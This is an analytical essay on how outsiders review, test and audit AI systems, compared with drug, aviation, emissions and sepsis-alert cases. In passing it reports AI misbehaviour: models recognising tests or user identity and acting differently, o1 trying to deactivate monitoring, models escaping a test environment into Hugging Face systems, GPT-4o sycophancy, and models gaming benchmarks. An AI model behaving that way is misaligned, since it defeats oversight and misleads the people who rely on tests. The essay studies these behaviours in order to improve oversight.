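More careful reading would not have revealed the problem, because the test results were accurate. The cars did produce low emissions in the laboratory, and Volkswagen had left out the one fact that made those results misleading. Regulators needed measurements from ordinary driving. The EPA later told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Other manufacturers may have done the same as Volkswagen. In a later review of European diesel cars, the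 ICCT found suspicious emission levels in 77% to 100% of the tests and vehicle averages it examined, though suspicious levels do not prove that a car has illegal software.

Volkswagen's test-detecting software is a close parallel to AI models that recognise tests. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software and could have told regulators about it, whereas a model may learn to tell tests from real use without its developer intending or noticing it. Emissions are also much easier to check, because the law limits nitrogen oxides and anyone with the right equipment can compare a car's exhaust with that limit. Most AI hazards have no agreed unit or legal limit, so a developer can more easily dispute an outsider's result.

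### Where each review broke down

| Case | Known to the maker | Written in the file | Read | Recognised | Acted on before wide harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Nerve damage, at least in Europe; not birth defects at first | Neither | Kelsey read about the nerve damage in a journal | She recognised that evidence on pregnancy was missing | Yes, in the United States |
| Nimrod | Partly; BAE Systems listed the fire hazard but did not assess it properly | Yes, as unfinished work | Not by the adviser, and not carefully by the ministry | No; the ministry graded it "Tolerable" | No |
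| 737 MAX | Yes, that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic | In fragments, partly out of date | In part, by separate groups | No | No |
| Volkswagen | Yes | No | There was nothing to read | Only from road tests | No |

In the three failures, someone at the company knew of the danger or had listed it, so a complete and candid file, read carefully, might have prevented all three. These cases therefore overstate what documents could do for AI, since the developer of an opaque system may not know of any hazard to disclose. Thalidomide is the closest match, because nobody at Merrell or the FDA knew about the birth defects when Kelsey began to object, and even a fully honest application could not have revealed them.

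### Refusing when the evidence is missing

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market without detecting that it caused birth defects. She could do this because Merrell had to show that the drug was safe, and she only had to show that Merrell had not done so. A reviewer with that power can block a product whose hazard is unknown to everyone, including its maker, because she only has to recognise a gap in the evidence. That may be much easier than recognising the danger itself.

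The price is that she will also hold up safe products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 products have a serious hazard. A reviewer who approves everything unless she finds a hazard, and who finds one in ten, will stop one dangerous product and let nine through. Now suppose that good safety evidence is missing for 60% of the dangerous products and 30% of the safe ones. A reviewer who refuses all of those will stop six dangerous products and hold up 27 safe ones. Compared with the first reviewer, she stops five more dangerous products, at a cost of

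27 / 5 ≈ 5.4

delayed safe products for each. Her approach is better if letting a dangerous product through does more than about five times as much harm as delaying a safe one. That was very likely true of thalidomide, because there were other sedatives. It might not be true of the first effective drug for a fatal disease.

If good evidence were missing equally often for safe and dangerous products, refusing products that lack it would at first do no better than rejecting products at random. Refusal could still help by making the company run the missing test or by allowing time for the hazard to emerge. Merrell never ran the pregnancy study, but news of the hazard arrived from Europe during about 14 months of delay. The United States benefited because other countries had approved the drug. If an AI developer releases a model everywhere on the same day, no country can learn from the others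 in this way, although releasing it to a small group of users first could serve a similar purpose.

A burden of proof also works only when reviewers can see that evidence is missing. The Nimrod's file would have failed at once because BAE Systems had labelled the gaps, but nobody applied the burden. Boeing avoided some of it by presenting MCAS as a change to an old system. Volkswagen appeared to meet it in full because its cars passed the required test.

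For AI, the hardest part may be deciding what evidence to demand. Kelsey asked a general question about long exposure in pregnancy, and it covered a type of injury she had not imagined. A reviewer of AI hacking tests could have asked Anthropic how it knew that its test environments had no internet connection, and refused to accept the supplier's description as an answer. The reviewer would not have needed a theory of how a model might misbehave. But reviewers can always think of another question, and a developer could never finish answering if every possible gap were a reason to refuse approval. Drug regulators have dealt with this by specifying in advance which studies they expect.

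In the case METR reviewed in May, Kelsey's approach would have delayed a model that, judging by METR's own tests, was not capable enough to pose the danger in question. The original report did not support its own conclusion, so a regulator following the approach would have refused to accept it until Anthropic supplied better evidence. That might have taken only a few weeks, but a few weeks matter more to a company whose rivals release new models every month or two.

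Reviewers also need the power to refuse a system. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish documents about a new frontier model, but they do not have to wait for an official to approve those documents. Customers have more power over their own purchases. A hospital could decline to use a chatbot for medicine doses until the developer provides test results in every language its patients speak, even if nobody has found a wrong dose.

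## What happens after a hazard has been reported

Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market until Merrell answered her questions. Most outsiders who find a hazard in an AI system can only tell the developer or publish what they found, and the developer then decides what to do. Doctors often did little in response to boxed warnings, even though a regulator had required them, so there is reason to doubt that AI companies act on findings from people with no authority over them.

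### How often developers respond in public

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for such responses. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

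The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Using those frameworks makes it harder for companies to object that outsiders judged them by standards other than their own. The researchers then looked at the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a company as having responded only if it had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed that measure to the finding.

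| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate public response | 154 | 86% of significant-risk findings |
| Significant-risk findings with such a response | 25 | 14% of significant-risk findings |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
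| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

The figure for binding action is less surprising than the figure for companies. Many of the findings are recent, and legislators usually need years to pass a law, while a company can add a filter in days.

### What the 86% measures

A company may fix a hazard without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found the problem. The study would count both as no response. Suppose companies fix a share r of the hazards and publish a share d of those fixes with proper credit. The study observes only the product:

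r × d = 25/179 ≈ 0.14

| Share of fixes published with credit (d) | Implied share of hazards fixed (r) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

We cannot determine from the public record which row is right. The true figure could even be below 14%, because a company can announce a safeguard that does not work. The Belfer Center researchers therefore report only limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

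A company may have legitimate reasons for silence. It may not want to help attackers, it may already have replaced the model, or it may think the finding is wrong. But a company that disagrees can say so, and the study's definition would miss that response too, because even a well-argued rebuttal is not a mitigation.

The study also covers only published evaluations. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators often work under confidential contracts and that their results reach the public inconsistently. Companies might act more readily on tests they asked for, and if so, the published findings would understate how often companies fix problems. Confidentiality has left no evidence for this, so I would not put much weight on it.

 

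Companies have sometimes publicly slowed their own work in response to hazards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the OpenAI models whose escape from a test environment prompted Anthropic's own review had broken into Hugging Face's production systems, an incident much harder to ignore than a paragraph in an evaluation report.

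### The update that felt "slightly off"

Warnings can also fail inside a company, where the people who raise them work alongside those who decide. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, especially because many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

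Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour had generally given good results. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also talked to the model, a step that OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

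OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucinations, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

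The good numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of user feedback as the training. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test that uses similar ratings records this as an improvement. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on user ratings.

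The testers' doubts look justified in hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. A company that cancelled every update somebody disliked would release very few. However, OpenAI could have delayed this update and built a test for whatever was bothering the testers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a concern has a 20% chance of being justified, and that a week's work has a 50% chance of confirming the problem if it is real. The delay then prevents a bad release 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), so it is worthwhile if a bad release does more than ten times as much harm as a week's delay.

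Outside reviewers had almost nothing to read about this update. OpenAI published system cards for big launches, but it had expected this change to be subtle, did not announce it proactively and put too little in the release notes. It has since promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates, to test for sycophancy, and to block launches over behaviour or personality problems even when the only evidence is qualitative. That last promise gives testers more influence, but it does not specify how many of them must object, or how strongly.

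### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

A developer can avoid some of these arguments by choosing a threshold before it sees the result. For example, the developer of a medical chatbot could decide that if more than one dose in 1,000 is wrong in any language, the chatbot will stop giving doses in that language. Someone who then found a rate of three in 1,000 would not have to persuade anyone that it was alarming.

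Developers' safety frameworks include a version of this process, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The developer first checks whether a model has reached a set level of a dangerous ability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, then assesses whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Many real thresholds are much vaguer than the one for the chatbot. Around the time of its o3 model, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high" risk threshold. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion or which results would change its mind. With a threshold this vague, the company still has to decide after seeing the results whether a model crosses it, when a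 launch may depend on the answer.

Well-informed people can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so what happens next depends on who makes that decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both of METR's judgements can be right, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

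The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, criticises company frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. Companies can also change their own rules, and the institute asks Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. These gaps have legal consequences because new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

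Cotra urges caution about precise thresholds because the science of how AI might escape human control is immature and has no settled way to measure the danger, so a number chosen today may turn out to be meaningless. This is a strong objection to treating a score as proof of safety, but a weaker one to a threshold that only triggers further investigation, because setting that threshold too low would only create some unnecessary work.

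### Someone to answer, and a date

A threshold has no effect if the finding never reaches someone who has to apply it. According to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, people who find a flaw in an AI system usually email one company, post the flaw on social media before somebody else does, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it. An email to one company does not warn other developers whose models may have the same flaw, and a public post may reach attackers before anyone has a fix.

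Software companies have a better system for security flaws. The finder usually reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fixed period, often 90 days, so the company has time to repair it but cannot delay forever. Many companies also pay for reports. According to the talk, Google gave researchers $12 million in one year. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to offer such rewards, but for most AI flaws there is no shared reporting system, payment or legal protection for the finder.

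A deadline for fixing a hazard is harder to set for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, whereas an AI developer may not know why a model misbehaves and may need to retrain it. But a named employee could respond within a few days, before the problem is fixed, by confirming the finding or disputing it with reasons, and by deciding whether to restrict the affected feature in the meantime. OpenAI, for example, restored an older version of GPT-4o before it fully understood what had gone wrong with the new one.

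### Testing the repair

After a repair, somebody has to test the system again, and a handful of successful runs proves little. In the tests described earlier, OpenAI's o1 tried to deactivate a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time. Suppose a developer retrained such a model and then saw no attempts in 20 independent runs. If the retraining had achieved nothing, the chance of that result would still be

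0.95^20 ≈ 36%

By the formula for clean tests, the developer would need 59 clean runs to bring this chance below 5%.

Repeating the same test will not show that the fault is fixed if the model has only learned to pass that test. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. The retest should therefore include situations that the developer did not use for the repair, preferably chosen by whoever found the fault. It also has to be repeated when the system changes, but Brundage and colleagues observe that companies often update their systems without a new outside assessment.

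### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that AI companies might respond more consistently if there were formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American rules for transport, drugs and auditing show what such arrangements can look like:

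| Who raises the problem | Who has to deal with it | Time allowed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board, after an accident | The Secretary of Transportation | 90 days to reply in writing | The Secretary must accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse, with reasons for any refusal |
| FDA, in a warning letter to a drug maker | The company | Usually 15 working days to reply | The FDA closes the case only after verifying the corrections |
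| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after inspecting an audit firm | The audit firm | 12 months to fix faults in its quality control | The board publishes its criticism if the firm has not fixed them |

The transport rule might be the easiest to copy, because the safety board can only require officials to respond to its recommendations, not to adopt them. AI evaluators could do something similar without becoming regulators, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that they publish recommendations alongside the developers' responses. It also proposes detailed public reports at least every quarter, which developers could not block. The audit rule suits hazards that are dangerous to describe, since the firm can keep the criticism private by fixing the problem in time.

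AI evaluators would need some outside support even to require developers to reply to their reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which usually decide whether it happens. An evaluator that demands answers may worry about losing its access. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which does such work itself, warns that even evaluators inside a company may achieve little if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

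Public pressure can get companies to reply even when no law requires it. Since 2005 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has used its *Company Response Mechanism* to invite companies to answer allegations of misconduct, and it has recorded 9,326 responses. *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* explains that the Centre asks for a reply before it posts a critical report, then publishes the two together. Readers can see both sides, and whether a company declined to answer.

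The centre cautions that a company's response rate does not reflect its conduct. AI developers could likewise answer every finding promptly and repair none of them. A public register of AI hazards would therefore need to record the retest result and the version of the system the evaluators tested, alongside the company's reply.

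## Checking documents against the system itself

Verification means checking a documented claim against something its author does not control. Retesting a repaired system is one form of it, but reviewers can also verify a developer's original claims before anyone has reported a fault. How much they learn depends on what the developer lets them see. Deeper access usually takes longer and puts more secrets at risk.

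### What a reviewer can check against

The kinds of evidence below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and the times are only approximate.

| Evidence | A false or missing statement it could expose | Cost in secrecy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other documents | A summary that omits awkward details published elsewhere | None if the documents are public | Hours or days |
| Staff interviews | A safety rule that employees often skip in practice | Some, since staff may reveal confidential plans | Days or weeks |
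| Raw test records | A failure rate that leaves out bad runs or depends on faulty scoring | Moderate, since records may contain dangerous answers and reusable test questions | Weeks |
| Queries to the released model | A claim that the model refuses requests that it in fact answers | Almost none | Days or weeks |
| The model without safeguards, or with its reasoning visible | A claim that the model lacks an ability that a filter merely blocks | High, since a leak could help people misuse the model | Weeks or months |
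| Weights (the numbers that make up the model) and training data | A claim that test questions never entered the training data | Very high, since a thief could copy the model | Months or years |
| Live use | A claim that a safeguard works in the product people actually use | High, mostly for users' privacy | Continuous |

Comparing documents takes little effort, and it let METR find the five changed answers in Anthropic's staff survey. But documents written by the same company may all repeat the same mistake.

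Employees can tell a reviewer where to look. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people.

Querying a released model is the easiest way to test a claim about its behaviour, because anyone with an account can do it. But a refusal is hard to interpret. A chatbot that won't help with a weapon may not know how, or a filter may have blocked an answer that an attacker could still get. Brundage and colleagues therefore think auditors need versions without safeguards to establish how dangerous a system could be if its safeguards failed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds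 that testing through queries alone has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

Training records can answer questions that no amount of querying the model would. For example, an inspector with access to them could have seen that Anthropic's scoring software was reading the model's reasoning in 8% of training episodes. With access to the weights, a reviewer can examine the model's internal activity, or retrain it to see whether an apparently missing ability comes back, but cannot establish from the weights how the model will behave in a new situation.

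Companies can limit the risk of showing such material. Reviewers can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do before a merger. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides each side's material from the other during a test, but by January 2026 they had used it only on small models outside real products.

People often sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but "grey-box" is ambiguous. *Expanding External Access* uses it for limited access to a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the records of a system in use, such as its logs, standing instructions and actions, but not to the model's internals. A contract should list what the reviewer will get rather than promise "grey-box access".

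Grey-box access in the second sense typically belongs to a business that has built a product on another company's model. A regulator called in after an accident usually starts with only inputs and outputs. A hospital may therefore be better able than the government to check how its chatbot behaves in daily use.

### How the drug regulator redoes the analysis

Drug companies must give the FDA each trial's protocol, or advance plan, and the data on individual patients, and the FDA makes unusually thorough use of both. In guidance quoted by Schuette (2023), the FDA also asks for the source code used to produce the main and secondary results on whether the drug works.

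Turner (2005), in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, writes that FDA reviewers typically go back to the protocol to check that the company did not choose its hypothesis after seeing the results. FDA statisticians then try to reproduce the company's findings from the raw data. Journal reviewers usually have neither the protocol nor the data, so they have to trust the company on both points.

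Checking a published result against the study's protocol can change the conclusion. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the painkiller celecoxib. A prominent article reported less major bleeding with celecoxib than with similar drugs, based on six-month results. The protocol had specified one year, and regulators' analyses of the one-year results did not confirm the benefit.

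Redoing the calculation can also catch ordinary mistakes. A trial published in 2018 reported that a self-management programme for people with a chronic lung disease had significant benefits. The researchers later discovered, by chance during a further analysis, that a coding error had swapped the two groups of patients, so the programme had in fact done harm. The article was in print for ten months before its retraction.

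Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a review in which 35% of published reanalyses reached different conclusions from the original studies. The 35% figure is not an error rate, because researchers who confirm a result have less reason to publish, and two reasonable methods can give different answers. Few people outside regulatory agencies try to reproduce results. Of 172 requests for data from one large US repository between 2000 and 2016, only two were to reproduce a result.

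This kind of checking takes time and skill. Burgwinkel and colleagues gave five small teams of doctoral students the data from a German cancer trial. Most teams reproduced the key findings, but it took months of preparation and a five-day meeting. The organisers first had to write a guide to the variables because the data came without one.

European regulators can request patient-level data but are still learning how to use them routinely. In a survey for the European Medicines Agency's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, 83% of participants saw added value in having the data from the start. They thought a full statistical analysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks. The pilot had covered only five applications by then, all from companies that volunteered. Participants also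 said the regulators needed more statisticians and programmers.

### The same check for an AI test

An AI developer could give a reviewer a dated test plan, the complete transcripts of the tests and the code that scored them. The plan would specify which model the developer would test, how many times, what would count as a failure and which results would cause concern. The transcripts would have to include any runs the developer later excluded.

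Suppose a developer reports that its medical chatbot gave two wrong doses in 1,000 tests. By comparing the results with the plan, the reviewer might discover that the developer had planned to test six languages and reported only four. Running the scoring code again would confirm the arithmetic but would repeat any error in the code, so the reviewer should also read some of the answers that the code marked as correct. If 2% of those were in fact wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 150 would be

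1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

In that case the true failure rate would be about 2.2%, eleven times the published figure.

Reviewers with access to an AI model can rerun part of a developer's test and see whether they get similar results. This gives them an advantage over the FDA, which cannot easily repeat a drug trial.

Reanalysis cannot reveal a hazard that no test covered, and the records still come from the developer. Drug regulators address the second problem by inspecting some of the clinics where trials took place. In the European pilot, 93% of respondents on that subject thought patient-level data could help choose which clinics to inspect. For AI, an inspector could examine the computers that ran the tests, looking for faults such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests.

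### The Epic sepsis model

One of the best-documented cases of outsiders checking a vendor's claim involves a sepsis alert used in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, released the alert in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 5, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, so the AUC is 5/6, or about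 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on records of 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

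The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic based its figure on sepsis identified from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after clinicians had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Hospitals want to know about sepsis that their doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's figure did not measure how well the tool detected it.

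This version was a fairly simple statistical formula, so opacity was not the main problem. A reader who knew how Epic had defined sepsis would still have needed patient records to work out the effect on the AUC. The hospitals had those records, and any with enough patients and a capable analyst could have run a similar check. Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

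This does not describe Epic's current model. In 2022 the company released a second version that each hospital can train on its own patients' data, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so this time Epic's claim broadly held up. The original model scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

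Hospitals should still check the new version for themselves. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic does not consider the scores reliable at that point. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that the second version's AUC in one hospital group was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used.

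In reply to the review of the older studies, Epic told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that most of them concerned its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. But even though testing had exposed the problem, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report.

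### METR's access to four companies

Hospitals could check the sepsis model because they had their own patients' records. Nobody outside an AI company has comparable evidence about models that the company uses only internally, unless the company shares it. METR obtained some of this evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR also received non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. Separately, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and found weaknesses in it.

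METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started to operate without permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down. METR could state the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed, which its *Progress Report* (2026) attributes to the depth of access. METR also thinks regular reviews of a whole company are more promising for this kind of risk than one review per released model, because a model can be dangerous before its release.

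The companies could not veto the report, as Anthropic could with two of METR's earlier reviews of its risk reports. They did keep other powers:

- Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise their confidential information. METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
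- They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits in response, but it had not asked for their approval.

Because companies had the right to withdraw, readers cannot tell whether a fifth one took part and left. If METR had announced the participants at the start, readers would have known whom to ask, and silence about a fifth company would be more informative.

METR says that, except where it explicitly noted otherwise, the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, though the report lost several interesting supporting details. To protect its working relationships, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of limited use to a customer choosing between them.

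In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk teams and letting them publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any right to remove material defeats the purpose. That seems too strict, since some details would help attackers, but "proprietary" is a broad word, and someone other than the company should decide what it covers.

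*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the company and the evaluators agree on access before a review begins, so that the company cannot restrict it when the evaluators find something worrying. The terms should be flexible, because evaluators cannot know in advance everything they will need to see. In return, the company could log what the evaluators look at and check that they stay within the agreement.

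### Four levels of assurance

When outsiders audit an AI company, its customers need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | Could detect | Could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
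| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; samples of test and training logs; interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
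| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also checks of computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest practical difference is between the first two levels. Auditors at AAL-1 largely take the company's word for what they cannot test, while those at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. AAL-2 auditors also repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public is using. This is the closest the scheme comes to what FDA statisticians do.

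Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. By the time they wrote, in January 2026, auditors had run early pilots at AAL-1. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Many of them work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a stake in the idea, though they openly describe what each level would miss.

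METR's report has features of more than one level. METR examined companies rather than a single product, which is more typical of AAL-2, but the assessment covered only one month and relied on information the companies supplied.

An accurate audit of one product can still give a false impression of a company. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while its internal models have fewer safeguards and more permissions. The model behind the January 2026 break-in, for example, was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that the public never used. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company and to state which systems they did not examine. They also think auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

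### What testing adds to reading

Suppose that reading a developer's documents catches 10% of hazards, as in the invented example at the start, and that testing the system catches 40%. Of 100 hazards, reading catches 10 and leaves 90. If the two methods miss hazards independently, testing catches 40% of those 90, which is another 36. Together they catch

1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46

or 46%. Adding testing to reading raises the share by 36 percentage points, while adding reading to testing raises it by only six.

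It is optimistic to assume that testers' findings are independent of the developer's, because both may use the same lists of possible harms, the same standard questions, or test environments from the same supplier. Testers are then more likely to miss a hazard that the developer never thought of.

To see the effect, suppose that half of all hazards are of a kind that neither the developer nor the testers have considered, so both methods miss all of them. To keep the same overall rates, reading must catch 20% of the other half and testing 80%. Together they catch

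0.5 × [1 − (0.8 × 0.2)] = 0.42

The loss of four points looks small, but it grows when another team, as good as the first, tests the system again:

| Assumption | Reading and one round of testing | Reading and two rounds of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 46% | 68% |
| Everyone overlooks the same half of hazards | 42% | 48% |

With shared blind spots, more testing of the same kind would never bring the total above 50%. Money for a second audit is therefore better spent on a team with different methods, or on people who know a particular use of the system, such as nurses who give out medicines in several languages.

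The best reason to read first is that documents can help testers decide where to look, which the calculation also leaves out. If reading helped the testers catch 50% of the remaining hazards instead of 40%, the total would rise to 55%. A section with vague claims or no figures would be a good place to start.

### When the model knows who is asking

Testing has some limits even with full access. Besides recognising tests, a model may adapt to the person testing it. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI company. Some older models mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder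 to detect.

Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it does not detect that it is being observed, which in practice means during live use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real conversations do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and a reviewer needs evidence from both tests and live use. Tests can expose a hazard before it hurts anyone, and records of live use can show whether the model behaved as well with the public as it did in the tests.

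### When the system changes after the audit

Even a perfect audit describes a system at one time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that later changes to its tools, filters or instructions can make the findings misleading within days or weeks. If, to take an invented figure, there is a 5% chance each week of a change that invalidates a finding, the chance that the finding still holds after 12 weeks is

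0.95^12 ≈ 54%

An audit that takes three months could therefore be partly out of date by the time anyone reads it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors could review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, re-examine a model after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor its behaviour continuously for changes. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically if any of them changed.

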